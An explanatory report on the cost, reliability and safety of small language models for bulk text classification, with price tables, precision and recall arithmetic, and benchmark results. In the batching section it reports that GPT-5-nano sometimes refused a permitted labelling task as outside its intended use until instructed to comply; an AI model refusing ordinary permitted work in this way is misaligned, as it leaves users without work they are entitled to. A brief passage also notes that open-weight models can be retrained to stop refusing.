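# Small, cheap AI models for bulk classification: cost, reliability and safety

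## What small models are and how a labelling job is judged

A small model is the fast, low-priced language model at the bottom of an AI company's range. Organisations use small models for large numbers of small tasks. A clear example is bulk classification, in which a program sends the model thousands to billions of texts and the model gives each one a single label from a fixed list. Shops can use this to sort customer emails, social networks to sort posts, and research groups to sort newspaper archives. The labels cost very little, but their reliability is harder to judge, partly because the most obvious score, the percentage of labels that are right, can be excellent even when nearly all the texts a system flags are false alarms.

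### The range of models

In June 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a range of three models. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) presents Sol as the flagship, Terra as a balanced model for everyday work and Luna as the fast, affordable one. Three months later the line-up had changed. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) puts GPT-6 Astra at the top, Sol in the middle and Luna at the bottom, as the high-volume option for tightly defined jobs. The version number therefore matters as much as the name, since Sol was a flagship in GPT-5.6 but not in GPT-6. OpenAI's rival Anthropic calls its small model Haiku and its larger ones Sonnet, Opus and Fable. The current Haiku, version 5.5, came out on 7 October 2026 and costs a fiftieth as much per token as Opus 5. Suppliers charge by the token, a unit of text equal to about three quarters of an English word.

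"Small" is used loosely here and in practice means low-priced. Suppliers' product pages describe these models by price, speed and purpose, but don't list the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

The gap in ability between small and large models is narrower than the gap in price, partly because of distillation. Engineers have a large model answer many prompts, then train a small model to produce the same answers. They can also train it to match the probabilities that the large model gave to the alternatives. For example, the large model might rate a customer's email as 70% likely to be a complaint, 25% a refund request and 5% anything else. These probabilities carry more information about how complaints overlap with refund requests than the label "complaint" alone, so the small model doesn't have to learn the distinction from raw text. The gap has also narrowed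 because training in general has improved. Suppliers clean and choose their data more carefully each year, and they can reuse methods developed for their largest model in smaller ones.

Suppliers publish little about how they train their models. Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Haiku 5.5. That is consistent with distillation but doesn't prove it, since the entry for the much larger Opus 5.5 also lists such data. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Luna with methods similar to those it used for Astra, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026).

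Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, published when the model was released in October 2025, says it codes about as well as Sonnet 4, a leading model five months earlier, at a third of the cost. In July 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Luna equal to the leading models of a year earlier, at about 6 cents for work that used to cost a dollar, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode*. Both comparisons are the suppliers' own, and neither measures labelling. They make it plausible that a cheap model can sort texts as well as an expensive one could recently, but they don't show it for any particular job.

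Small models still fall behind on long tasks with many dependent steps. Riley (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model*, notes that Anthropic continues to point customers with complex coding work to Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Labelling has almost none of that difficulty. The text is usually short, the permitted answers are all in the prompt, the reply runs to a few words, and a mistake on one item does nothing to the next. It is also the kind of work where volume makes price decisive. That is presumably why Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* names classification among the model's main uses, and why OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes a model for "cost-sensitive, high-volume workloads". (The suppliers have their own interest too, of course. A customer who labels a billion posts a month buys a lot of tokens.)

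### One labelling job, step by step

Anthropic's *Ticket routing*, a guide for software developers, describes a complete labelling job in which a company wants each customer message to reach the right team.

Someone at the company first writes instructions telling the model that it is a classification system for support requests, that every request gets exactly one label, and what form the reply must take. The prompt then lists the labels, in this case three: "Support, Feedback, Complaint", "Order Tracking" and "Refund/Exchange". Nine sample messages follow, each with its correct label, to show the model how to apply the categories. Only the item to be classified changes between calls, and the program pastes it into a marked slot in the prompt.

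In one of the guide's examples, a customer is angry about pop-up advertisements, has spent twenty minutes looking for a phone number, and wants to know what address the company has on file. The model replies with a sentence of reasoning and then the label, "Support, Feedback, Complaint", between two tags. The program extracts the label and routes the message. In a simpler design, from another Anthropic example, the model receives a set of guidelines and a text and can answer only ALLOW or BLOCK.

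To test whether this works, the company needs messages whose correct labels it already knows. These gold labels usually come from trained people who have read the same definitions. The program runs the test messages through the model and counts how many of its labels match the gold labels. Anthropic gives 95% accuracy on 100 test messages as an example of a threshold. A sample that small gives only a rough estimate. If a model gets 95 out of 100 right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%, and at 89% its error rate would be more than double the 5% measured in the test.

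Gold labels also depend on how the categories are worded. In a second guide, Anthropic's *Content moderation*, the model checks user comments against a list of unsafe categories, one of which is "Specialized Advice". The comment "It is a great time to invest in gold!" passes when the model is given only the category names. When the developer adds definitions, the same comment counts as a violation, because the definition of specialised advice mentions guidance on investments. The earlier label was a reasonable reading of a vague category. When a model and its testers disagree, then, the fault may lie in the instructions, and a more capable model won't necessarily fix it.

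Some messages are hard to classify however the instructions are worded. A customer who complains of waiting two weeks for a parcel may really be asking where it is. A model may classify an angry message by its tone instead of its request, and a message with two problems has to go to one team. Anthropic recommends including such cases in the instructions as worked examples. Where the messages vary too much for that, a program can look up the most similar known examples for each new item. Anthropic says this raised accuracy from 71% to 93% in one demonstration. The guide reserves the larger Sonnet for jobs that need deep subject expertise, complex reasoning or a great many categories.

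Language models took over this job from crowd workers, who label items for a few cents each through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Researchers were already testing the idea before ChatGPT became widely known, in papers such as *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022). *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) made it popular. In that study, ChatGPT labelled 6,183 tweets and news articles for relevance, topic, stance and framing, with no worked examples in the prompt. It was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd workers on average, and it cost under $0.003 a label, roughly a thirtieth of the price. Its labels also matched from one run to the next more often than human labellers agreed with each other, although a model can be consistently wrong. *GPT Assisted Annotation of Rhetorical and Linguistic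 Features* (2024) recounts several of the cautions that soon followed, including Reiss's finding that ChatGPT-3.5 labelled inconsistently and a warning from other researchers that performance depends so heavily on the data and the task that each new task needs its own validation. Suppliers have long since replaced the model behind the 2023 figures, but the warning applies equally to its successors.

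### Counting the errors

Many labelling jobs involve finding one kind of item among many others, such as threats among comments or fraudulent claims among legitimate ones. In these jobs, a model can flag an item that doesn't belong to the category (a false positive) or miss one that does (a false negative).

Recall is the share of truly positive items that the model flags, so false negatives lower it. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, so false positives lower it. A model can get perfect recall by flagging everything, and it can usually get high precision by flagging only the most blatant cases, so neither figure means much alone. The false-positive rate is the share of truly *negative* items that the model wrongly flags. People often confuse it with precision, with serious consequences.

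Take one million messages, of which 1,000 are real threats. A model finds 95% of the threats and wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless messages. That sounds like a good model. Here is what it returns:

| | Real threats | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 20,930, or about 4.5%, so more than nineteen in every twenty flags are wrong. This happens without any malfunction, because wrongly flagging just 2% of 999,000 items produces 19,980 false flags, far more than the 950 correct ones.

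Improving recall enough to catch all 1,000 threats would raise precision only to 4.8%. The false-positive rate matters far more. For even half of the flags to be correct, it would have to fall from 2% to just under 0.1%, a twentyfold reduction.

Plain accuracy conceals all of this. The model in the table gives the right label to 98.0% of messages. A program that flags nothing at all would score 99.9%. A better summary is macro-F1, which starts from the F1 score of each category:

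F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is a kind of average of precision and recall that stays low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the simple mean of the F1 scores across all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. It is usually given on a scale from 0 to 100. In the example, the threats get an F1 of about 8.7 and the harmless messages about 99.0, for a macro-F1 of 53.8. The program that flags nothing gets 50.0, so by this measure the apparently good model is only a little better than using no model.

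On a test set of 500 threats and 500 harmless messages, the same model would flag 475 of the threats and 10 of the harmless messages, for a precision of 97.9%. Test sets are often balanced like this because rare items are hard to collect and testers want enough of them. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over from such a test to real traffic if the messages are of a similar kind, but precision has to be recalculated using how common the category is in real traffic. A small random sample isn't enough to measure precision either, because 100 messages drawn from the million would contain no threats nine times in ten.

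The model is still useful as a first filter. It cuts the messages a person has to check from a million to 20,930, and one in every 22 of those is a real threat, compared with one in every 1,000 before. Relying on the model alone for the final decision would work very badly, because about 21 of every 22 messages it flags are not real threats. Anthropic suggests a similar division of work in its moderation guide, where the model assigns risk levels and the platform automatically blocks high-risk messages and sends users with many medium-risk ones to a person. Human reviewers may not be able to keep up, though. Anthropic's costing example assumes a platform with a billion posts a month, 3% of them flagged, which is 30 million flags a month.

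### What "less restricted" can mean

People who label unpleasant material sometimes choose a small model because they have heard that it is less restricted than a large one. "Less restricted" can mean three different things, and a model that is less restricted in one sense may not be in the others.

A supplier may put fewer filters around a model that it judges less capable of serious harm. These filters are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic released Haiku 4.5 under a lighter safety standard than Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, explaining at the time that the model posed only limited risks of helping anyone make weapons. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5, the safety document published with the model, likewise ties that model's lighter safeguards to its weaker hacking skills. But this leeway shrinks as small models improve. Anthropic now treats Haiku 5.5 as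 able to give significant help with known chemical or biological weapons and filters it accordingly, though without the broader limits on biology research that it places on Opus 5.5. That difference could matter to someone sorting virology papers, but it almost certainly won't affect someone sorting insults.

A model may also have weaker trained refusals, meaning that it is less likely to decline a request even where no filter is running. Smaller models don't always refuse less. In Anthropic's tests, Haiku 5.5 refused slightly more of the harmful coding requests than Opus 5.5 did. Models with lighter filters don't always behave worse, either. In Anthropic's automated assessment, Haiku 4.5, which has the lighter standard, showed less misaligned behaviour than the two larger models under the stricter standard.

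Finally, a particular user may face looser rules. A supplier can agree by contract to switch off certain filters for a customer it has vetted, or to permit uses that its ordinary terms forbid. The user can also download an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, and run it on their own machines. This avoids the supplier's filters and account checks, and a user with some technical skill can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Open-weight models are a serious commercial option. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) describes cheaper Chinese ones as a source of pressure on both OpenAI and Anthropic.

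If a moderation team's model declines to label death threats, the cause is trained refusals, and moving to a model with lighter biology filters will not help. Changing to another model from the same supplier will not help a team whose contract forbids the work.

### What makes the work sensitive

Labelling can be sensitive because of the texts or because of how the labels are used. The texts may be private, such as medical notes or personal messages, or dangerous, such as instructions for making a weapon. The labels may cause someone to lose money, liberty or a right. A job can be sensitive in one of these ways without the other. Job applications are mostly bland, but a wrong label can prevent someone from getting an interview. A historian who sorts old extremist pamphlets by theme handles vile material, but a wrong label does little harm.

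Labelling errors can do some harm even in ordinary customer service. Anthropic advises companies to audit their ticket routing for bias and to keep accuracy within 2 to 3 percent across groups of customers, since a model that misroutes one group's messages gives those people slower help. The potential harm grows quickly when categories are rarer and the consequences are more serious. In the example of the million messages, if a flag means that a colleague takes a second look, the 19,980 false positives take some hours to read. If a flag closes the sender's account or goes straight to the police, up to 19,980 people are wronged, even though the model is right 98% of the time.

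## Price lists and the cost of a million labels

At late-2026 list prices, labelling a million short texts cost about $55 with a small model and about $2,200 with a large one. Both figures assume 500 input tokens per item, which cover the instructions and a text of a paragraph or two, and 10 output tokens for the label. Output tokens usually cost about five times as much as input tokens, but a labelling job produces so few that input makes up about 90% of the cost.

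| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Price as of | One million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.042 | no charge | 9 October 2026 | $21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.10 | $0.40 | 25 October 2026 | $54 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 12 October 2026 | $55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 1 December 2026 | $55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.00 | $5.00 | 7 October 2026 | $550 |
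| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $20.00 | 1 December 2026 | $2,200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 12 October 2026 | $5,500 |

The Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing*, and the two GPT-6 prices come from OpenAI's *Flagship models*. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), which was checked against Google's own list, names Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as Google's cheapest model. It is an old model, and in May 2026 Google was already describing the newer, more expensive Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as its "most cost-efficient".

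Jev, a decision model that TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, returns a choice from a given list with probabilities. It writes no text, so there is no output to charge for. Hoeijmakers (2026), in *Jev AI*, calculates that a billion input tokens would cost $42 at the advertised price. He had not tried the model, and he doubts that the published price alone shows how economical it will be at scale.

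These prices go out of date quickly. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, Axios reported. Less than two months later, it released GPT-6 Luna at half that or less. Prices can also go up. According to Morph, the price of Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, was due to double on 1 December, and the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double on 1 January 2027.

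### Discounts for patience and repetition

Few customers need to pay the list price for a large labelling job. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all charge half as much for both input and output if the customer submits the requests as a batch and can wait for the results. This discount lowers the cost of the example job to $27.50 on Haiku 5.5 and $1,100 on Opus 5.5.

The other big discount is for prompts that begin the same way every time, as labelling prompts do. With prompt caching, the supplier stores the processed instructions and reuses them on the next call. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store the instructions for five minutes, or twice the normal price for an hour. Each reuse then costs a tenth of the normal price, so five-minute caching saves money after a single reuse.

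Caching saves the most money when the instructions are long. Suppose a research group wants to apply a 5,000-token codebook of definitions and worked examples to a million 100-token posts. Without caching, Haiku 5.5 would cost $515, nearly all of it for processing the same codebook a million times. If nearly every call reads the codebook from the cache, the cost falls to about $65. The batch discount then halves that to about $32.50.

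Other choices raise the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge 10% more to keep processing in a chosen region, which customers with private texts may need. Using the tool feature to get replies in a fixed format adds at least 286 tokens to every Haiku 5.5 call. In the million-item example, those 286 tokens per call cost $28.60, more than half the original bill.

### Why a 90% price cut saves about 75%

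Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less per token than Haiku 4.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but Anthropic puts the average saving at about 75%. Riley gives two reasons for the difference. Longer prompts are only 50% cheaper per token, though prompts within the limit made up about 90% of the older model's requests. The new model also has a new tokenizer, which splits the same text into more tokens.

Anthropic says Claude Haiku 5.5 uses "slightly more" tokens per task. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) ran the same long prompt through both tokenizers and got about 1.25 times as many tokens from the new one. If that ratio holds generally, the real saving is 87.5% on short prompts and 37.5% on long ones. The average saving would be 75% if long prompts accounted for a quarter of the old spending, which is plausible for a tenth of the requests because each is so long.

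Most labelling prompts are short, so on this reckoning a labelling customer should do better than the average. But Haiku 5.5 writes out some reasoning before it answers, and the customer pays for this at the output price. The customer can set the effort anywhere from low to maximum, with medium as the default, but Willison found no way to switch the reasoning off. He tests each new model by asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum, about 36 times as much for the same one-line request.

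If Haiku 5.5 writes 200 tokens of reasoning per item, the million-item job needs another 200 million output tokens. These cost $100 and raise the bill from $55 to $155. The 200 is an assumption, and a customer should measure the real number on a few hundred items before budgeting. (Opus 5.5 would cost $6,200 with the same amount of reasoning, so the ratio between the two stays at forty to one.)

A million texts of 500 tokens each, as counted by Haiku 4.5, cost $550 to label on that model without reasoning. On the new model, the same texts cost about $69 with the extra tokens included, and about $169 with reasoning as well. The saving with reasoning is 69%, so even a job made up entirely of short prompts can save less than the advertised average.

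The 100,000-token threshold can also raise costs unexpectedly. A prompt of 100,000 tokens costs one cent to read, while one of 101,000 costs just over five, because the higher price applies to the whole prompt. Cached tokens count towards the threshold too. GPT-6 Luna's higher rate starts at 272,000 tokens and only doubles the input price. No single email or news article comes close to either threshold, but a prompt that holds hundreds of them can.

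### Putting many items in one prompt

People do build prompts like that, because it saves money. A customer who puts 25 texts in each prompt pays for the instructions once per 25 texts instead of once per text. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested how many texts can share a prompt before the labels get worse. They call the practice batching, but it is separate from the batch discount, and a customer can use both.

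The team took 3,962 tweets about content moderation from the 2023 study by Gilardi and colleagues. Two trained research assistants had coded each tweet, and their disagreements had gone to adjudication. The team tried nine group sizes, from 1 to 1,000 tweets, on eight low- and mid-priced models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, three of Google's Gemini models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. The models judged each tweet's relevance, topic and stance on a US internet law, and whether it framed moderation as a problem or a solution. The 963,151 classifications cost about $152 in total.

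For six of the eight models, putting 100 tweets in each prompt instead of one changed accuracy by no more than 2 percentage points and cut the token bill by more than 80%. Haiku 4.5 lost the least accuracy, never more than 1.1 points, even at 1,000 tweets per prompt. The Google and Alibaba models lost 3 to 4 points at that size. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points at 250 tweets and above, and many of their replies were too malformed for the program to read. GPT-5-nano began to lose accuracy at five tweets per prompt. With large batches, it sometimes refused the task as outside its intended use, until the team added an instruction to comply.

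Most models lost 5 to 9 points on relevance when given 1,000 tweets at once. Several improved at classifying topics, perhaps because having many tweets together made the topics easier to tell apart.

Pipal and colleagues also asked for several labels at once. Asking up to ten questions per tweet lowered accuracy by no more than 2.2 points, except on GPT-5-nano. With 25 questions, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. To test whether prompt length caused the drop, the team padded a four-question prompt with background text to the length of the 25-question one. The models did as well as they had without the padding, so the drop came from handling many sets of categories at once. The team estimates that combining both methods cuts the cost of coding 100,000 tweets on four questions from about $337 to under $50 on a mid-priced model, or under $10 on a cheap one.

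There isn't much reason to group more than about 25 items. If 400 of the 500 input tokens in the running example are instructions, groups of 25 cut the input to 116 tokens per item and groups of 100 cut it to 104. It can't go below 100, the length of the text itself. The risks keep growing with group size. The models in this experiment returned their labels as a list in the order of the tweets, so if a model skips one tweet, every later label can end up on the wrong tweet unless the program checks the count.

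The results are for short English tweets on one subject, and the team ran each condition once, with the tweets in a single order. At the largest sizes, the stance and topic scores come from one or two calls. The two models that collapsed were the only two whose reasoning the team could not turn off. That may be a coincidence, since they also ran with more randomness than the rest. But reasoning can't be turned off in Haiku 5.5 either, so the excellent result for its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, may not carry over.

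### Small models against fine-tuned encoders

An older alternative is to fine-tune an encoder, a much smaller language model, on labelled examples of the one task. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared three encoders (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four public test sets, at prices from 22 January 2026. The encoders ran on a rented server with two processors, and their cost is the typical time per item multiplied by the rent. The table shows the paper's costs per million items. The last column is this report's calculation, which applies GPT-6 Luna's price to the number of tokens GPT-4o used without worked examples in the prompt.

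| Test set | Fine-tuned encoders | GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 | Same tokens at GPT-6 Luna's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | $12–33 | $843–2,120 | $34 |
| Film review phrases (SST-2) | $5–8 | $192–600 | $8 |
| News topics (AG News) | $6–10 | $276–1,272 | $11 |
| Encyclopedia entries (DBPedia) | $7–11 | $463–2,702 | $19 |

Valdes Gonzalez concluded that encoders cost one to two orders of magnitude less, which was true in comparison with those two models. Nine months later, most of the difference was gone. GPT-6 Luna would cost about the same as the most expensive encoder on three of the four test sets, and with the batch discount it would cost less than the cheapest encoder on two test sets. These estimates assume a one-word answer with no reasoning. Two hundred reasoning tokens per item would add $100 to every figure in the last column, and the encoders would again be much cheaper.

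The encoder figures leave out training and assume that the server is always busy. Training also needs labelled examples, and the smallest training set in the study had 25,000. Crowd workers would charge about $2,250 to label that many, at the roughly nine cents a label implied by the 2023 comparison with ChatGPT. That cost makes the encoder much more expensive for a one-off job of a million items, but it adds only $2.25 per million when spread over a billion. An organisation can also run the encoder on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send private texts to an outside provider.

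Worked examples in the prompt were often poor value in this study. On the encyclopedia entries, they raised GPT-4o's input from 181 to 757 tokens, and it still did not beat the best encoder. On film reviews, they nearly doubled the token count but raised macro-F1 by only 0.05 points. On the short phrases, they improved results by about 3.5 points at twice the price.

### When the expensive model is cheaper

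With bills this small, the cost of the mistakes can easily exceed the cost of the labels. Whether a large model is worth its price depends on how many errors it avoids and what each one costs:

break-even cost per error = (large model's bill − small model's bill) / (number of items × difference in error rate)

If Opus 5.5's error rate on the million items is 5 percentage points lower than Haiku 5.5's, Opus avoids 50,000 errors for an extra $2,145, or about 4.3 cents per error. The large model is then cheaper overall if each error costs more than that. If the gap is only 1 point, the break-even cost rises to about 21 cents per error. Using the batch discount for both models halves the break-even cost.

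Four cents buys less than eight seconds of work from someone who earns $20 an hour. If a customer's message goes to the wrong team and an employee spends a minute reading it and passing it on, the error costs 33 cents. At that rate, Opus 5.5 justifies its higher price if it is about 0.65 percentage points more accurate than the small model. So for most jobs in which anyone acts on the labels, the forty-fold price difference is a weak reason to choose the small model. The small model may well be just as accurate on the task, which would be a good reason to choose it.

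Finding that out also costs money. A test that can detect a gap of 0.65 points needs several thousand gold labels. If two people spend 30 seconds each on 5,000 items, at the same wage, the test costs about $1,670, which is thirty times the Haiku bill and most of the price of using Opus. A customer who uses Opus still needs some test, because a large model can be wrong too. Hoeijmakers makes a similar point about Jev, whose low price doesn't include the work of building it into a system, checking its output and having people oversee it.

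The same arithmetic applies to grouping many items in one prompt. Groups of 25 would cut the $55 bill to about $17. If that lowers accuracy by 2 points, the customer saves $38 but gets 20,000 more errors, a saving of about a fifth of a cent per error. Most of the models that Pipal and colleagues tested lost less accuracy than this, and the savings may justify the risk for a job of billions of items. For a single job of a million items on a model as cheap as Haiku 5.5, grouping hardly seems worth the trouble.

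The calculation uses an average cost per error, which can mislead because some errors are far more serious than others. An unnecessary review of a harmless message costs a few cents, while a missed threat could lead to a death. The company saves $2,145 by choosing the small model, but the person whose account it wrongly closes bears most of the harm from that mistake. A company that counts only its own costs will therefore buy less accuracy than it should. It can also avoid much of the extra expense of the large model by using a cascade, which passes only the hard items to that model.

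### Labels nobody would have paid for

Cheap labels also make it worthwhile to label things that people would not have bothered with before. The name Jev refers to William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist who observed that using coal more efficiently could increase total consumption, because the lower cost created new demand. Hoeijmakers expects a similar effect as small judgements are built into ordinary software, such as checking every document for sensitive information or sorting every message before anyone reads it. OpenAI made the same case for its July price cut, and its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists the classification of customer interactions among the jobs that "can become economical to run broadly".

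These are a forecast and a sales pitch, and neither measures how much new labelling has happened. But the arithmetic makes the prediction believable. On the running example's assumptions, a platform with a billion posts a month would have paid $550,000 a month to label them all with Haiku 4.5, and would pay $55,000 with Haiku 5.5, or $155,000 with reasoning. The experiment by Pipal and colleagues is itself a small example of new labelling. At nine cents a label, crowd workers would have charged about $87,000 for its 963,151 classifications, and a university probably wouldn't have paid that much to study how many tweets fit in a prompt.

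The new jobs are likely to be the least carefully checked. If a set of labels is worth only $100 to an organisation, it can afford $55 for the labelling but not several hundred dollars for gold labels to test it, because those take people's time, which has not become cheaper. High prices also used to limit how much private text anyone could sort. An employer who wanted to classify a million staff messages by mood or loyalty once had to pay people to read them, and can now do it for tens of dollars.

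## Benchmark comparisons of small and large models on labelling tasks

On 15 social-science labelling tasks in September 2026, large models scored on average 4 to 10 macro-F1 points (on a 0-to-100 scale) higher than the small model from the same supplier. That average is a poor guide to any particular job, because the small model did just as well on some tasks and scored 20 points lower on others.

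### Eighteen tasks under one protocol

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models and several decision models on 7,977 texts with gold labels. The texts, labels and prompts came from Ziems and colleagues' evaluation of 2023 models. Each of the 18 tasks has a fixed list of answers. One of the simplest tasks is to decide whether a news headline is misinformation, and the hardest is to pick which of 114 stock types a film character belongs to.

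Each task had at most 500 items, and many of the samples held equal numbers from every category. The prompts contained no worked examples. The OpenAI and Google models ran at low reasoning effort. Every language model had to state its confidence, but asking for this barely changed accuracy. Ibrahim and Zaki registered their analysis plan in advance. They used three tasks (stance, implicit hate, and the role each comment plays in a discussion) as a pilot and based their main results on the other 15.

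### Small and large models from the same supplier

The table gives macro-F1 scores for nine of the tasks, with the small model first in each pair. The last column shows the 2023 scores of RoBERTa, a fine-tuned encoder.

| Task | Guessing | Haiku 4.5 / Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna / Sol | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite / 3.1 Pro | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation in headlines | 50.0 | 82.0 / 83.0 | 81.5 / 81.5 | 83.9 / 83.4 | 81.6 |
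| Political leaning of short passages | 33.3 | 60.7 / 60.4 | 61.4 / 65.0 | 65.3 / 64.3 | 64.8 |
| Humour | 49.5 | 61.7 / 60.4 | 62.0 / 64.6 | 63.6 / 63.3 | 73.1 |
| Whether a conversation will turn toxic | 50.0 | 59.9 / 60.6 | 58.2 / 63.0 | 60.5 / 57.9 | 64.6 |
| Empathy in peer support | 33.3 | 26.3 / 30.4 | 27.3 / 27.3 | 25.0 / 31.4 | 71.6 |
| Persuasion in conversations | 50.0 | 65.9 / 72.7 | 56.3 / 68.2 | 63.2 / 75.0 | 33.3 |
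| Whether a word has changed meaning | 50.0 | 59.8 / 76.0 | 65.0 / 79.6 | 73.2 / 84.7 | 62.3 |
| Political leaning of news articles | 33.3 | 59.3 / 79.3 | 67.1 / 76.7 | 69.5 / 79.7 | 85.1 |
| Type of implicit hate (pilot task) | 16.7 | 32.5 / 59.7 | 50.2 / 54.7 | 49.5 / 55.0 | 62.5 |

Over the 15 main tasks, Opus 5 beat Haiku 4.5 by an average of 9.7 points, and Fable 5.1, the most expensive model in the study, beat Haiku by 8.5. Sol beat Luna by only 4.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Flash-Lite by 4.2. Haiku's age probably explains a good part of why the Anthropic gap is larger. Haiku 4.5 is a generation older than Opus 5, so the gap reflects a year's progress as well as model size. Luna and Sol belong to the same generation, and Google's Flash-Lite has a later version number than its Pro.

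The gap between small and large models tends to be wide on the same tasks for every supplier. All three large models were clearly better at judging the leaning of news articles, spotting changes in word meaning and analysing persuasion, but none had a real advantage on misinformation. With a 20-point gap, like Anthropic's on news articles, the large model is cheaper overall at late-2026 list prices if each error costs more than about a cent.

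A small model can score close to a large one because both do badly. Misinformation is the only one of these tasks on which the scores were both close and high. In predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic, the models scored 58 to 63 points, and guessing gets 50. On empathy, Luna and Sol tied at 27.3, and all six models in the table scored below guessing. That task has three grades of empathy, and the models that Ibrahim and Zaki examined closely put most replies in the lowest one.

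A gap of one or two points between a small model and a large one may be due to chance. Ibrahim and Zaki tested each language model against the decision model Jev, and most of those differences have an uncertainty of three to five points either way. They didn't test small models against large ones, but the uncertainty there should be similar.

### Replies that the program could not use

The widest gap in the table, on implicit hate, is largely due to Haiku 4.5's unusable answers. The task is to sort hateful messages that avoid open slurs into six types, such as threats, stereotypes and irony. Haiku gave no usable answer for 266 of the 498 messages, compared with five for Opus 5. According to a caption in the paper, invalid replies were excluded from the scores, but the published accuracies are only possible if those replies were counted as errors. If so, Haiku was right on about 55% of the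 messages it labelled and Opus on about 60%.

That comparison isn't quite fair either, since Haiku may have answered the easier messages, but it shows that Haiku's main problem was that it often gave no usable answer. A customer who saw only the scores of 32.5 and 59.7 would conclude instead that Haiku can't tell a threat from a stereotype. The paper doesn't record whether the unusable replies were refusals or badly formatted. Size alone doesn't explain them, since Mistral Medium, which is not particularly cheap, gave 368 on this task and Luna gave only 30.

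Haiku also failed to give a usable answer for 93 of the 114 film characters, which accounts for much of its score of 3.0 on that task. No model did well on it, as even Opus scored only 26.2. Haiku answered every time on the news articles, so the 20-point gap there reflects a real difference in judgement.

Forcing a model to choose from the list of permitted labels can reduce unusable answers. Ibrahim and Zaki tried this on Gemini 3.8 Flash, a mid-priced Google model. Its score on film characters rose by 11.4 points, but its median score over the main tasks rose by less than one point because it had rarely given unusable answers on the other tasks.

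### Price and accuracy across the range

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a mid-priced model, had the highest median score on the main tasks, at 66.9. Fable 5.1 had a median of 65.3, at about nine times the measured cost, and Opus 5 had 63.9. Flash was the best language model on seven of the 18 tasks, while Fable was the best on none, partly because more than 300 of its replies were unusable. The small model, Flash-Lite, narrowly had the top score on misinformation and on the leaning of short passages. Considering only a supplier's cheapest and most expensive models can therefore mean missing a better one in between.

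Jev, the decision model that only picks from a list, trailed the best language model on 14 of the 15 main tasks, by a median of 11.6 points. It scored higher only on identifying dialect features in Indian English, by 64.0 to 59.8, a lead that could be due to chance.

The 11.6-point gap overstates Jev's weakness, because Ibrahim and Zaki picked the best model for each task using the same items on which they then measured the gap. No customer could know the winner in advance, and some winners were partly lucky. Measured the same way, even Opus 5 trails the best model for each task by a median of 2.3 points, Flash-Lite by 6.4, Luna by 7.3 and Haiku 4.5 by 9.1. When Ibrahim and Zaki allowed for this luck, only one of their verdicts changed. Jev's own median score of 58.1 is almost the same as Luna's 58.2 and a little below Haiku's 59.9, so its accuracy is similar to that of the small models.

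The cleanest evidence on the effect of size comes from Kev, a set of open-weight imitations of Jev. Its developer trained three versions on identical data, so only the underlying model differs. The median score rose from 41.9 to 50.8 as the model grew from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but only to 53.3 at 9 billion. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical questions, found a similar levelling off with price. Accuracy climbed 22 points as the cost of a thousand questions rose from 5 to 27 cents, but only another 1.5 points over the next seven-fold increase. Most of the smaller models still fell well short of human experts. Answering medical questions is not labelling, but the pattern fits the results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, where most of the benefit of paying more came well before the top of the range.

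### Models trained for one task

Ziems and colleagues published RoBERTa scores for 17 of the tasks. On nine of these, the 2023 RoBERTa scores were higher than those of all 19 language models from 2026. RoBERTa beat Haiku 4.5 on 11 tasks and Luna on 11. Its largest lead was on empathy, where it scored 71.6 and the best language model scored 31.4.

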